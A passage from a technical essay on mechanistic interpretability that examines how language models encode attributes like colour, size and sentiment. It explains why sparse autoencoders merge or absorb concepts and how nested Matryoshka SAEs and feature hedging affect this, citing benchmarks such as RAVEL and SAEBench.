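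*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes the country, continent and language of cities, reports more modest results. Half of its test prompts are about the attribute that the swap targets and half are about another, so leaving the vector unchanged again scores about 50 per cent. At the best layer, DAS scored 85 per cent for continent, 67 for country and 70 for language in Gemma-2 2B, and 83, 64 and 70 in Llama-3.1 8B. Public SAEs scored 72, 56 and 59 in Gemma and 72, 57 and 57 in Llama. Masks over the plain entries of the vector did as well or better in most of these cases.

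This comparison is fairer to SAEs than the original one, because Mueller and colleagues chose the latents by training a mask on the swaps. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs alone, uses a similar mask to decide which latent values to transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The number of latents a mask selects also matters for our question, because if it takes fifty latents to change the country, there is no evidence of a single latent for "France".

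Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, drop the requirement for correct answers. Their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. For RAVEL, the rule is

target = γ × (source's answer) + (1 − γ) × (base's answer)

where each "answer" is the model's own probabilities over the list, and γ is 1 if the prompt asks about the swapped attribute and 0 otherwise. Across MIB's tasks, they report results on a par with supervised training on the same amount of data. The rule is a compact definition of causal independence, and it shows how much of the separation the training asks for. These methods search for a subspace that behaves independently, and their success means that one exists. It does not mean that the model's own computation divides the vector in the same way.

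### Colour, size and sentiment

RAVEL's physical objects come closest to the running example, since their attributes are category, colour, size and texture. In Llama2-7B, with familiar objects in new prompts, MDAS changed the colour in 61.5 per cent of swaps and the size in 46.0 per cent. It preserved the other attributes in 83.1 per cent of the colour swaps and 87.8 per cent of the size swaps. With new objects, it changed the colour and the size in only about 20 per cent of swaps each. The same layer still contained information about both attributes, since a linear classifier could read the size of new objects from it with 86 per cent accuracy and the colour, which has more possible values, with 49 per cent. For physical objects in Llama3-8B, Sun and colleagues obtained Cause and Iso scores, averaged over the attributes, of 85.0 and 97.9 with MDAS and 92.7 and 97.2 with HyperDAS.

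These are strong results, but RAVEL's colour prompts test the usual colour of a kind of thing, such as an apple. The type determines that colour, whereas in the running example a text may describe a red car or a blue one. A model could look up the typical colour of apples in one way and keep track of a particular car's colour in another.

The evidence for a single axis is strongest for sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that one direction captured most of the sentiment across a range of models and tasks, with positive text at one end and negative at the other.

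This makes sentiment a signed axis, with opposite values in opposite directions from a midpoint. Colour differs because red, blue and green exclude one another without being opposites, so a move away from red could be towards either of the others. In the simplex geometry that Park and colleagues derived for exclusive categories, eight colours need seven dimensions.

An SAE treats the two cases differently because its activations can't be negative. One latent can push towards positive sentiment, but a second, with roughly the opposite decoder direction, has to push towards negative. Neutral text may need neither. Eight exclusive colours would normally need eight latents, although seven and an offset could do the job. For size, there are two possibilities. If small, medium and large lie on a line with medium in the middle, then

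v_medium = (v_small + v_large) / 2

and two latents are enough. If the three form a triangle, "medium" needs a component of its own. Subtracting "small" from "large" can't settle this, since there is a line through any two points. We have to check where the middle value falls.

Some attributes fit neither pattern. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year as points on another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. If the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, these coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because their squares always add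 up to 1. Splitting the circle into two axes would therefore create attributes that can't vary freely. Seven latents, one for each day, can still reconstruct every point, but the list of latents doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

Sun and colleagues mention curved arrangements as a limitation of HyperDAS, which looks for linear subspaces. A circle lies within a two-dimensional subspace, so swapping that subspace can still move the whole circle. Curved arrangements that overlap with other attributes would be harder to handle.

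### Correlated directions

The most direct evidence against orthogonal attributes comes from Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They constructed 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. For each axis, they computed an average activation vector for every word in ten antonym pairs, then averaged the differences between the paired vectors. They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on the same scales.

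A word's position along an axis matched the human ratings fairly well, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to over 0.8 across the axes in the two Llama models. The angles between the axes also matched the survey. For example, people who rated a word as beautiful also tended to rate it as soft, and those two axes pointed in similar directions. If all 32 axes had been orthogonal, any three principal components would have explained about 9 per cent of their variance. The first three explained more than 45 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. The first component was close to a general contrast between good and bad, so sentiment overlaps with many other attributes.

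The overlap affected the models' answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline added an axis to the activation of a word, then asked the model to choose between the two ends of a different scale. For a word with activation w and an axis f of length one, the change was

w′ = w + 0.33 |w| f

The word then moves by 0.33 |w| cos(f, g) along another axis g, also of length one, which is about a tenth of the length of w when the cosine is 0.3. As expected, the side effects were larger between axes with a higher cosine. They were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general and that its attributes are no further apart.

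This rules out a separate orthogonal axis for every attribute, but it is weaker evidence against causal independence. "Beautiful" and "ugly" differ in how favourable they are as well as in beauty, and an average over such pairs contains both differences, so the good–bad component may come partly from the choice of words. Kozlowski and Boutyline also did not look for a direction that changes beauty while leaving softness alone. DAS and MDAS found very different subspaces for a city's country, and the same could happen here. Finally, Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes are close together where people's judgements are correlated, so the axes of attributes that vary freely, such as colour and size, should be closer to right angles.

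An average axis also hides variation between words. Hu and colleagues found that changing the context moved abstract words in more varied directions than concrete ones, with rank correlations between concreteness and directional spread of −0.21 to −0.41. A fixed direction may therefore describe an attribute of concrete words better than one of abstract words.

Correlated directions are only an inconvenience for SAEs. The decoder can add directions at any angle, and as long as none of them is a combination of the others, only one set of weights gives a particular sum. The encoder has to correct for the overlap, as with the readings in the colour-and-size example. Correlation does, however, affect which attributes appear together in the training data. If beautiful things are usually soft, using a single latent for both may reduce the sparsity penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction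 error.

### Attributes that apply only to some things

An attribute such as profession applies to people but not to apples. RAVEL avoids this problem by giving each entity type its own attributes, so every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. Kozlowski and Boutyline instead place every word on every scale, including words that neither end really describes. A projection of zero on a signed small–large axis could then mean that something is medium-sized or that, like Tuesday, it has no size. A pair of SAE latents, one for small and one for large, has the same ambiguity because both are inactive in either case.

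Because some attributes apply only to certain entities, attributes that are otherwise independent can also be correlated. Suppose a tenth of the entities in a collection are people, and only people can be nurses or French. Among people, 10 per cent are nurses, 20 per cent are French, and profession and nationality are independent. Then 0.2 per cent of all entities are French nurses. But 1 per cent of all entities are nurses and 2 per cent are French, so if the two were independent across the whole collection, only 0.02 per cent would be French nurses. The actual share is ten times higher because both attributes require a person. To test for independence, we have to look only at entities that can have both attributes.

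"Nurse" implies "person", so a profession can sit under a single category in a tree. "French" is harder to place because people, wines and cities can all be French. It has several alternative parents but, unlike the colours in the running example, does not apply to everything. RAVEL includes both the country of a city and the country in which a laureate was born, but treats them as separate attributes. A simple extension would be to take the subspace learned for laureates' countries of birth and swap its values between Paris and a Japanese city. If the model then placed Paris in Japan, it would have a shared representation of countries that one set of latents could capture. If it didn't, the model itself might be storing "France" more than once, and an SAE with two copies would be describing it accurately.

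## Why do sparse dictionaries merge attributes that vary independently?

Sparse dictionaries merge independent attributes because using one latent for a combination is sparser than using several latents for its parts. Even if a model represents colour and type in separate directions, an SAE can lower its loss by using a "red dog" latent instead of "red" and "dog" latents wherever the two occur together. We can calculate this reduction in loss and use it to predict which attributes merge first.

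### The saving from one merger

Suppose that "red" adds the vector u to a token's activation and "dog" adds v, where u and v have length one and are orthogonal. The activation for a red dog is then u + v. Two separate latents can reconstruct it exactly, each with an activation of 1. So can a single latent with the decoder direction

d = (u + v) / √2

and an activation of √2. The separate latents have an L0 of 2, and their L1 cost, which is the sum of the activations, is also 2. The merged latent has an L0 of 1 and an L1 cost of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so a penalty on either quantity favours the merger. (The L1 comparison only makes sense if decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise training could make any latent cheaper by shrinking its activation and lengthening its direction.)

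Merging n orthogonal attributes lowers the L1 penalty from n to √n. If two unit directions have cosine c, their sum has length √(2 + 2c), so merging them lowers the penalty by 0.59 when c is 0 but only by 0.21 when c is 0.6. L0 drops from 2 to 1 in both cases. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it limits how many latents can be active at once, and merging can let four latents represent six concepts.

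All of this assumes that the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. If "red" is sometimes twice as strong as "dog" and sometimes half as strong, no single direction reproduces every red dog, and the extra error offsets part of the saving from merging them.

### The cost in latents

Mergers use up dictionary entries. In the running example, an entity has one of ten types, eight colours, three sizes and three sentiments. If each attribute contributes an orthogonal unit vector, the main options are as follows.

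| What the dictionary merges | Latents | Active per token | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Size with sentiment | 10 + 8 + 9 = 27 | 3 | 3.41 |
| Type with size, and colour with sentiment | 30 + 24 = 54 | 2 | 2.83 |
| All four attributes | 10 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 720 | 1 | 2 |

The first merger removes one active latent from every token and adds only three latents to the dictionary. The last merger, from two active latents to one, adds another 666. In the fully merged dictionary, "red" has 90 copies, one for each combination of type, size and sentiment. If all values are equally common, we therefore expect the attributes with the fewest values to merge first, and complete merging to be rare.

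The saving also depends on each attribute having exactly one value at a time. If one activation contained three types and three colours, separate storage would need six active latents, whereas all nine matching combinations would fire in a merged dictionary. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, a co-author gives a counterexample of this kind to show that SAEs don't always find combinations. In principle, three merged latents would be enough, because the sum is the same however the types and colours are paired. But the encoder is a fixed function that gives all nine combinations the same score, so it can't pick out three that include each type and colour once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* treats the fixed encoder as a source of failure in itself, because older methods that search for the best latents for each input have guarantees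 that SAEs lack.

### Which combinations merge first

A dictionary can merge individual combinations of values without merging whole attributes. For example, it can keep its general "red" and "dog" latents and add one for red dogs, so that each red dog activates one latent instead of two. The total reduction in active latents is proportional to P(red, dog), so the most common combinations should merge first.

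Real frequencies are very uneven. Suppose the most common type is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on, and that the same holds for colours. The most common of the 80 type–colour pairs then makes up 12.6 per cent of all entities and the rarest 0.16 per cent. Ten merged latents for the ten most common pairs would cover 48 per cent of entities and lower the average L0 by 0.48. If all pairs were equally common, ten merged latents would lower it by only 0.125. Correlation also increases the benefit of merging some pairs, because a pair such as "red" and "apple" is more frequent than the separate frequencies predict.

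In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an SAE to learn, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. They also describe a published dictionary that had no general latent for English prepositions but had one for prepositions in scientific and statistical texts and another for those in discussions of poetry.

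A larger dictionary makes merging more attractive because merged latents compete for space with concepts that the dictionary still lacks. Take an L1 penalty with weight λ. A new latent for a missing concept that occurs with probability q, and adds a vector of length one, removes q from the average error but adds about λq to the penalty. A merged latent for a pair with probability p saves about 0.59λp. If λ is 0.1, the merger is the better use of the space once the pair is roughly 15 times as common as the commonest missing concept. A small dictionary lacks many common concepts, so few pairs qualify. As the dictionary grows, the missing concepts become rarer and more pairs pass the threshold. (A nested dictionary changes this calculation, because its first latents must also reconstruct the input without the later ones.)

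In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A transplanted latent that lowered the reconstruction error carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raised the error overlapped with latents already there. Latents whose decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest SAE, and the other 57 per cent overlapped with its latents. When the team swapped overlapping latents into the smaller SAE in place of its own, the average L0 (the number of active latents) fell. Some overlapping latents closely resembled several of the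 smaller SAE's latents, as a merged latent would.

### A toy experiment

It is hard to prove that a latent in a real language model merges concepts, because we don't know the correct concepts. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) therefore chose the concepts themselves. Their setup was inspired by the coloured shapes in Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023). Each input had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes". The four pairs were equally common, and the strengths ranged uniformly from 0 to 1. A small network learned to compress these inputs from four numbers to two and then restore them. It placed the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis.

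Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the compressed activations h, minimising

|h − ĥ|² / |h|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

with five values of λ between 0.01 and 1 and five learning rates. When the colour and shape in an input were always equally strong, most decoder directions lay off the original axes and so mixed a colour with a shape, although few settings came close to the exact diagonals that would stand for pairs. Of the five runs that they show for one setting, only one found even a single original direction. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs settled on the diagonals almost every time. An extra penalty on overlapping decoder directions didn't help. Finally, they gave 75 per cent of the inputs only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs then found the original directions, but not reliably.

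Readers of the post questioned whether these were failures. With equal strengths, every activation lies exactly on a diagonal, and nothing in the SAE's training data favours the original axes. Evan Anders accepted the criticism of this dataset and wrote that the features in the data were not the ones he had intended.

The case with independent strengths is more informative, but it doesn't show one latent doing the work of two. Take an input with strengths a and b, where a is the larger. The original directions have an L1 cost of a + b. Two diagonal latents can also reconstruct the input exactly, at a cost of

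(a + b)/√2 + (a − b)/√2 = √2 a

On average, a + b is 1 and √2 a is about 0.94, so the L1 penalty is about 6 per cent lower for the diagonals. Both solutions have two active latents on almost every input, so an L0 penalty would be essentially the same for both. The experiment therefore confirms only the L1 part of the argument.

Two colours and two shapes are also a special case, because they make four pairs and four single values, so merging needs no extra latents. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original values when each attribute has many, because each pair is then rare. The running example also suggests this, since it takes 24 latents to represent the single values and 720 to represent the combinations, though small attributes and the most common combinations could still be merged.

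### Taking latents apart

If the latents of a large SAE are combinations, we should be able to break them down. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They learned 2,304 "meta-latents" from the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs, with an average of four active for each direction.

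A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. The "rugby" latent split into sports activities, words beginning with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues. The latent for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities. To test the breakdowns more widely, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It picked correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent with its nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction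 became only slightly worse.

These results show that many latents in a large dictionary contain the content of broader ones, but they are weaker evidence that independent attributes merge. Einstein is always a scientist and always famous, so "scientist" and "famous" are joint parents of "Einstein" rather than facets that happened to coincide. The geometry of Park and colleagues also predicts that a narrow concept's vector contains the vectors of the broader ones. It matters whether the SAE's general "scientist" latent is also active on "Einstein", because if it is, the Einstein latent doesn't have to supply that content again.

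The meta-latents also explain only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be noise or content specific to Einstein. The multiple-choice test used random alternatives, so a rough topic match was often enough to pass. A comparison with a simple baseline would help, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that such baselines matched fully trained SAEs in its experiments.

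### Absorption with two parents

Mergers of facets need extra latents. When the narrow concept already has a latent of its own, that latent can take over the content of its parents without any extra room. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated this for one parent. They generated data from four orthogonal features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of both features, and the first latent stopped firing whenever the second was active. (The independent case doesn't show that independence prevents merging, because this SAE had no spare latents for combinations.)

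Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the general latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" component. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent.

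The same arithmetic applies when a concept has two parents. Suppose "dog" adds u, "young animal" adds v, and puppies also have their own component w, where u, v and w are orthogonal unit vectors. An adult poodle is then u, a kitten is v, and a puppy is u + v + w. Absorption can happen here in two steps.

1. At first, three latents with directions u, v and w are all active on a puppy. L0 is 3 and the L1 cost is 3.
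2. The "puppy" latent takes over the content of "dog". Its direction becomes (u + w)/√2, and "dog" stops firing on puppies. L0 is 2 and the L1 cost is 1 + √2, or 2.41.
3. The "puppy" latent also takes over the content of "young animal". Its direction becomes (u + v + w)/√3, and neither parent fires on puppies. L0 is 1 and the L1 cost is √3, or 1.73.

The reconstruction is exact at every stage. The second takeover saves more L1 cost than the first (0.68 compared with 0.59), so there is no reason for training to stop halfway. The encoder can also produce the gaps easily. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, explain that each latent in a standard SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, and that is enough here. If x_u, x_v and x_w are the amounts of the three vectors in an activation, then

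f_dog = max(0, x_u − x_w)

f_young = max(0, x_v − x_w)

f_puppy = √3 max(0, x_w)

Only "dog" fires for a poodle, and only "young animal" fires for a kitten. For a puppy, the two subtractions reduce both "dog" and "young animal" to zero, so only "puppy" fires.

The gaps can differ greatly in size. If puppies make up 10 per cent of the dogs in a text collection and 40 per cent of the young animals, the "dog" latent misses 10 per cent of its cases and the "young animal" latent misses 40 per cent. The hierarchy also loses its links, because activation coverage falls from 1 to 0 for both parents and "puppy" looks like a concept with no parents. If training ends at the second stage, coverage is 1 for "young animal" and 0 for "dog". "Puppy" then appears to have a single parent and to fit into a tree, although the language model represents both parents.

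### When the combination is a concept in its own right

Some frequent combinations should have their own latent. Red wine has properties that don't follow from being red and being wine, such as having tannins and going with particular foods, and a model has to store these facts. Leask and colleagues found a latent for "make sure" in their 1,536-latent SAE whose closest matches in the 768-latent SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. This may be because the smaller SAE couldn't represent some of the phrase's information by combining latents for the phrase's parts, although it may just have lacked a latent for one of those parts.

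Whether a model works with combinations also depends on how it joins concepts together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe schemes that multiply vectors instead of adding them, which turn m concepts into as many as m² separate directions. They also describe an additive scheme in which a token keeps its own concepts and adds a transformed version of the previous token's:

z = x + A y

Here A is a fixed matrix, so "red" has one direction when it describes the current token and another when it describes the previous one. An SAE that learned both directions would have two latents for one concept, but it would describe the model correctly. Wattenberg and Viégas present these mechanisms as possibilities and leave open how much real networks use them.

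*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that an SAE trained on one layer can't show whether the model uses attributes separately or in combination. If the activations contain blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, four merged latents give an L0 of 1, while separate latents for colour and shape give an L0 of 2. The SAE will learn the merged latents even if later layers read colour and shape independently. In other cases separate latents are sparser, and the SAE will learn those even if the model uses combinations. One commenter replied that this matters little, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers together give the effect of "red". That is true when explaining a single output, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to suppress "red" and has to find 90 latents first.

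The activations can still provide a first clue. If a model only adds colour to type, then averages over many texts should satisfy

x(red wine) − x(white wine) − x(red car) + x(white car) = 0

A clear remainder would mean that at least one of the four combinations has its own component in the activations, but the model may not use that component.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. A researcher could remove the "red" and "wine" components from a "red wine" latent and then switch off what is left, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". If the model's answers about tannins change but those about colour and drinks do not, the model uses the combination. If nothing changes, the latent is probably only shorthand for its parts. Swapping "red" for "white" gives a second test. If later layers use only the parts, the model should treat the result as white wine in every respect. If some answers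 still fit red wine, the combination has a representation that the swap didn't change.

A model could well read colour from "red" for one question and recall tannins from "red wine" for another. An accurate dictionary would then need latents for "red", "wine" and "red wine", with the first two as parents of the third. The sparsity rule would still favour a "red wine" latent that absorbs both parents.

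## How does a nested dictionary handle several parents and several attributes?

A nested dictionary can give "puppy" two parents and let "red" combine with any type, using only one latent for each concept. It sorts latents into levels but doesn't link them, so any latent can be active alongside any other. Training may still produce a worse dictionary. The nesting discourages specific latents from absorbing general ones, but it discourages independent attributes from merging only if their latents fall in the right levels.

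### The prefix loss

The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls, has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, and only the training loss differs. The designer picks a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, where m_n is the whole dictionary, and adds up the reconstruction error at every size:

loss = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + … + |x − x̂_n|²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from only the offset b and the first mᵢ latents. These latents are a prefix, and the latents that each prefix adds to the previous one form a block. The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from falling out of use.

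Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents in their main experiments on Gemma-2-2B. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one after the first 30,720 contributes only to the last. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the active latents it contains. The five reconstructions made training about 50 per cent slower.

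These prefixes are fixed, whereas a random-prefix version draws new prefix lengths for every batch from a distribution that favours short ones. The two versions performed similarly, but the fixed one did slightly better on some tests.

Most of the active latents come from the first block. In a smaller nested dictionary of 36,864 latents, an average of 32 were active on each token, and 22 of those were in the first block of 2,304. The other four blocks had two or three active latents each.

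### Levels without links

This loss has no term for parents, so a nested dictionary permits any DAG and never requires a copy. The dictionary also doesn't record the DAG, so a researcher has to infer the parents of "puppy" from which latents are active together.

Nesting helps keep both parents active. In the earlier example, an adult poodle is u, a kitten is v and a puppy is u + v + w, where u, v and w are orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose the first block contains "dog" and "young animal" and the second contains "puppy". If both parents are active on a puppy, the first prefix misses only w, and its squared error is 1. If "puppy" absorbs both parents, nothing in the first prefix is active, and its squared error is 3. Absorption still makes the full reconstruction sparser, but with nesting it adds 2 to the loss on every puppy.

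Now suppose that "young animal" is in the second block with "puppy". Every prefix that contains one also contains the other, so "puppy" can absorb "young animal" without increasing the loss, while "dog" remains protected in the first block. "Puppy" then appears to have only one parent. Both parents are protected from absorption only if each is in an earlier block than the child. This follows from the loss function, but Bussmann and colleagues did not test it.

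Bussmann and colleagues found second parents in a viewer they built for a small model trained on children's stories. The viewer compares ordinary SAEs of increasing size and links a latent to one in the next smaller SAE if their activations are similar enough on the tokens where the first is active. Some latents passed this threshold with several latents in the smaller SAE, so the links often formed a DAG. To simplify the display, they kept only each latent's strongest link, so the trees in the viewer are partly a result of that choice.

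### "Red" and "triangle"

Merging "red" and "triangle" into one latent means that a red triangle needs one active latent instead of two. The following argument about how the prefix loss affects this advantage is our reasoning, not a reported result. Suppose "red" adds u, "triangle" adds v, and a merged latent reconstructs red triangles exactly and keeps the separate "red" and "triangle" latents inactive. The extra error then depends on the positions of the three latents in the dictionary's order.

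| "Red" | "Triangle" | "Red triangle" | Extra squared error per red triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | First block | Second block | 2 |
| First block | Second block | Second block | 1 |
| Second block | Second block | Second block | 0 |

In the top row, the first prefix could reconstruct the red triangle perfectly before the merger and reconstructs none of it afterwards. If the merged latent were in the fifth block, the same loss would occur in four prefixes and the extra error would be 8. But the merger also frees one place for a latent whose activation was slightly too low to be selected. If that activation is 0.3, the latent removes about 0.09 of squared error from each prefix that contains it, or at most 0.45 over five prefixes. In that case, the merger adds more error than it removes in the first two rows.

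In the bottom row, every prefix contains either all three latents or none, so the nesting has no effect and the incentive to merge is the same as in an ordinary SAE. This may be common, because with 22 active latents in the first block and two or three in each of the others, roughly half of all pairs of active latents share a block.

The limited space in the first block gives pairs of attributes some protection from being merged. If we ignore the offset, a "red" latent removes P(red) from the average error and a "red triangle" latent removes 2 × P(red and triangle). The merged latent therefore removes more error only if more than half of red things are triangles. In the running example, which has ten types and eight colours, "red" removes 0.125, "dog" removes 0.1 and "red dog" removes only 0.025. An early block should therefore fill up with single values first, unless two attributes are strongly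 correlated. But once the common single values have their latents, the choice is only between a merged latent and latents for whatever is still missing, as in an ordinary dictionary.

### Attributes with no natural order

"Punctuation mark" is more general than "comma", so it makes sense to put it first. "Red" is neither more nor less general than "dog" or "small", but training still has to order them, and it puts the latents that remove the most error first. A latent's level therefore depends on how common and how strong its concept is. For nested categories, this order usually matches generality because a parent is at least as common as its child, but facets have no order of generality to match.

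As a result, the values of one attribute can end up in different blocks. In the running example, types and colours have the same uneven frequencies as before, while the three sizes are equally common, as are the three sentiments. If all values are equally strong, the 12 that remove the most error are the three sizes, the three sentiments, the three most common colours and the three most common types. A first block with 12 places would hold these, and the other five colours would be in later blocks. A researcher who treated the first block as a list of the broadest concepts would find "red" there but not "purple", although both are colours.

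In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) introduce an ordered SAE that makes every latent its own block, so no two latents share a level. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible solution recovers the true concepts in order of frequency. One condition is that the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are concepts, which leaves no room for extra merged latents. Frequency also can't order eight equally common colours. Swapping two of them would leave the loss unchanged, so their order would depend on the random initialisation.

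### What the experiments measured

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a tree structure. Each of 20 features had its own direction and could occur only if its parent was present. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size kept the parent latents active, and its decoder directions matched the true ones with small errors. No feature had two parents, the data contained no independent attributes as such, and neither SAE had spare latents for combinations of features. The experiment shows that nesting can prevent absorption when features form a tree, which is the easiest case for it.

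The Matryoshka SAE performed strongly on the same kind of problem in Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE spread the information over three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70 per cent against 72. The test also checks only one parent at a time, here the first letter. A latent for "short" could absorb a second parent, such as "adjective", and still pass if it did not absorb "starts with S".

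Bussmann and colleagues measured composition indirectly in two ways. The first measure averages each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent. A "red triangle" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with "red", so latents that merge attributes raise the average. The average was substantially lower for Matryoshka SAEs. But a "puppy" latent that has absorbed "dog" also has a cosine of 0.71 with u, the direction of "dog", so absorbed parents raise the average too. Since the absorption rate fell so sharply, less absorption could explain much of the difference.

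The other measure uses meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into simpler ones. For the largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55 per cent in the BatchTopK directions. The gap widened as the dictionaries grew, because the BatchTopK figure rose while the Matryoshka figure stayed about level. Again, a lower figure means less shared content of any kind. It is also hard to judge how much composition 42 per cent represents without knowing how much variance a meta-SAE would explain in a dictionary with no composition.

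Spurious correlation removal is a closer test of independent attributes. The experimenter trains a classifier to recognise a profession from texts in which profession and gender always coincide, so it learns to rely on both. The experimenter then switches off the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier becomes better at judging profession alone. It can improve only if the two attributes have largely separate latents. Matryoshka SAEs clearly outperformed the six other designs on this test. They also did so on a related test, which removes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. These results are the best evidence that nesting helps separate attributes. They don't show that each attribute value has a single latent, because the experimenter may switch off many latents at once.

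Wang and colleagues, by contrast, tested SAEs on synthetic data with no hierarchy. They generated 100 features in 80 dimensions, and each example combined five of them, drawn according to frequency alone. They matched the latents of 100-latent SAEs to the true features and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.48 for an ordinary SAE, 0.50 for a fixed-prefix Matryoshka SAE and 0.48 for a random-prefix one. Dividing the dictionary into five groups made almost no difference when no concept was more general than another. Their ordered SAE reached 0.81, but in a second set of synthetic experiments it was only about as consistent between runs as the other designs and had a higher reconstruction error.

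RAVEL, the attribute-swapping test, would be the natural way to test facets, but Bussmann and colleagues did not report scores on it. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) compared a modified Matryoshka SAE with the ordinary Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs from SAEBench. They name RAVEL as one of two tests where their version did particularly well, but they show the scores only as curves. Their modification reuses a small core of latents from earlier training runs, so we can't tell from its success whether the nesting helps.

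Nesting should help with some RAVEL attributes more than others. Being in France implies being in Europe, so "Europe" is a parent of "France". If "France" absorbs "Europe", swapping the country latent also changes the continent, and nesting should reduce that problem. Latitude and longitude have no such relation, so nesting should help less with them. A single average over all attributes would hide this difference.

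### Blending in the inner levels

The nesting relies on small dictionaries learning clean general concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that they often don't. When a dictionary has no room for a concept, any latents correlated with that concept take on part of it.

The reason lies in the squared error. Suppose that a dictionary has an offset and one latent, whose activation is 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. The decoder direction with the lowest error is then

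d = (average of x when the concept is present) − (average of x when it is absent)

Suppose two concepts have orthogonal directions f₁ and f₂, and the latent stands for the first. If the concepts are independent, f₂ contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. If the second concept occurs in 20 per cent of the cases of the first and never without it, d is f₁ + 0.2 f₂. If the second concept is less common with the first than without it, d includes a negative multiple of f₂.

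Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in single-latent SAEs trained on such data. With independent concepts, the latent did not mix in the second concept, and the offset included f₂ scaled by 0.2, the second concept's frequency. With a parent and a child, the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing when the concepts were only positively correlated, but not when they formed a hierarchy or were negatively correlated. When each correlated concept had its own latent, the SAE separated them.

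If attributes vary freely, an early "red" latent should not take on any of the "dog" direction. In ordinary text, however, most attributes are correlated to some degree. If 30 per cent of red things are fruit and only 10 per cent of other things are, a "red" latent in a block with no room for "fruit" will carry about 0.2 of the fruit direction. Mutually exclusive values are negatively correlated, so if "red" has an early latent and "blue" doesn't, the "red" latent takes on a small negative amount of the blue direction.

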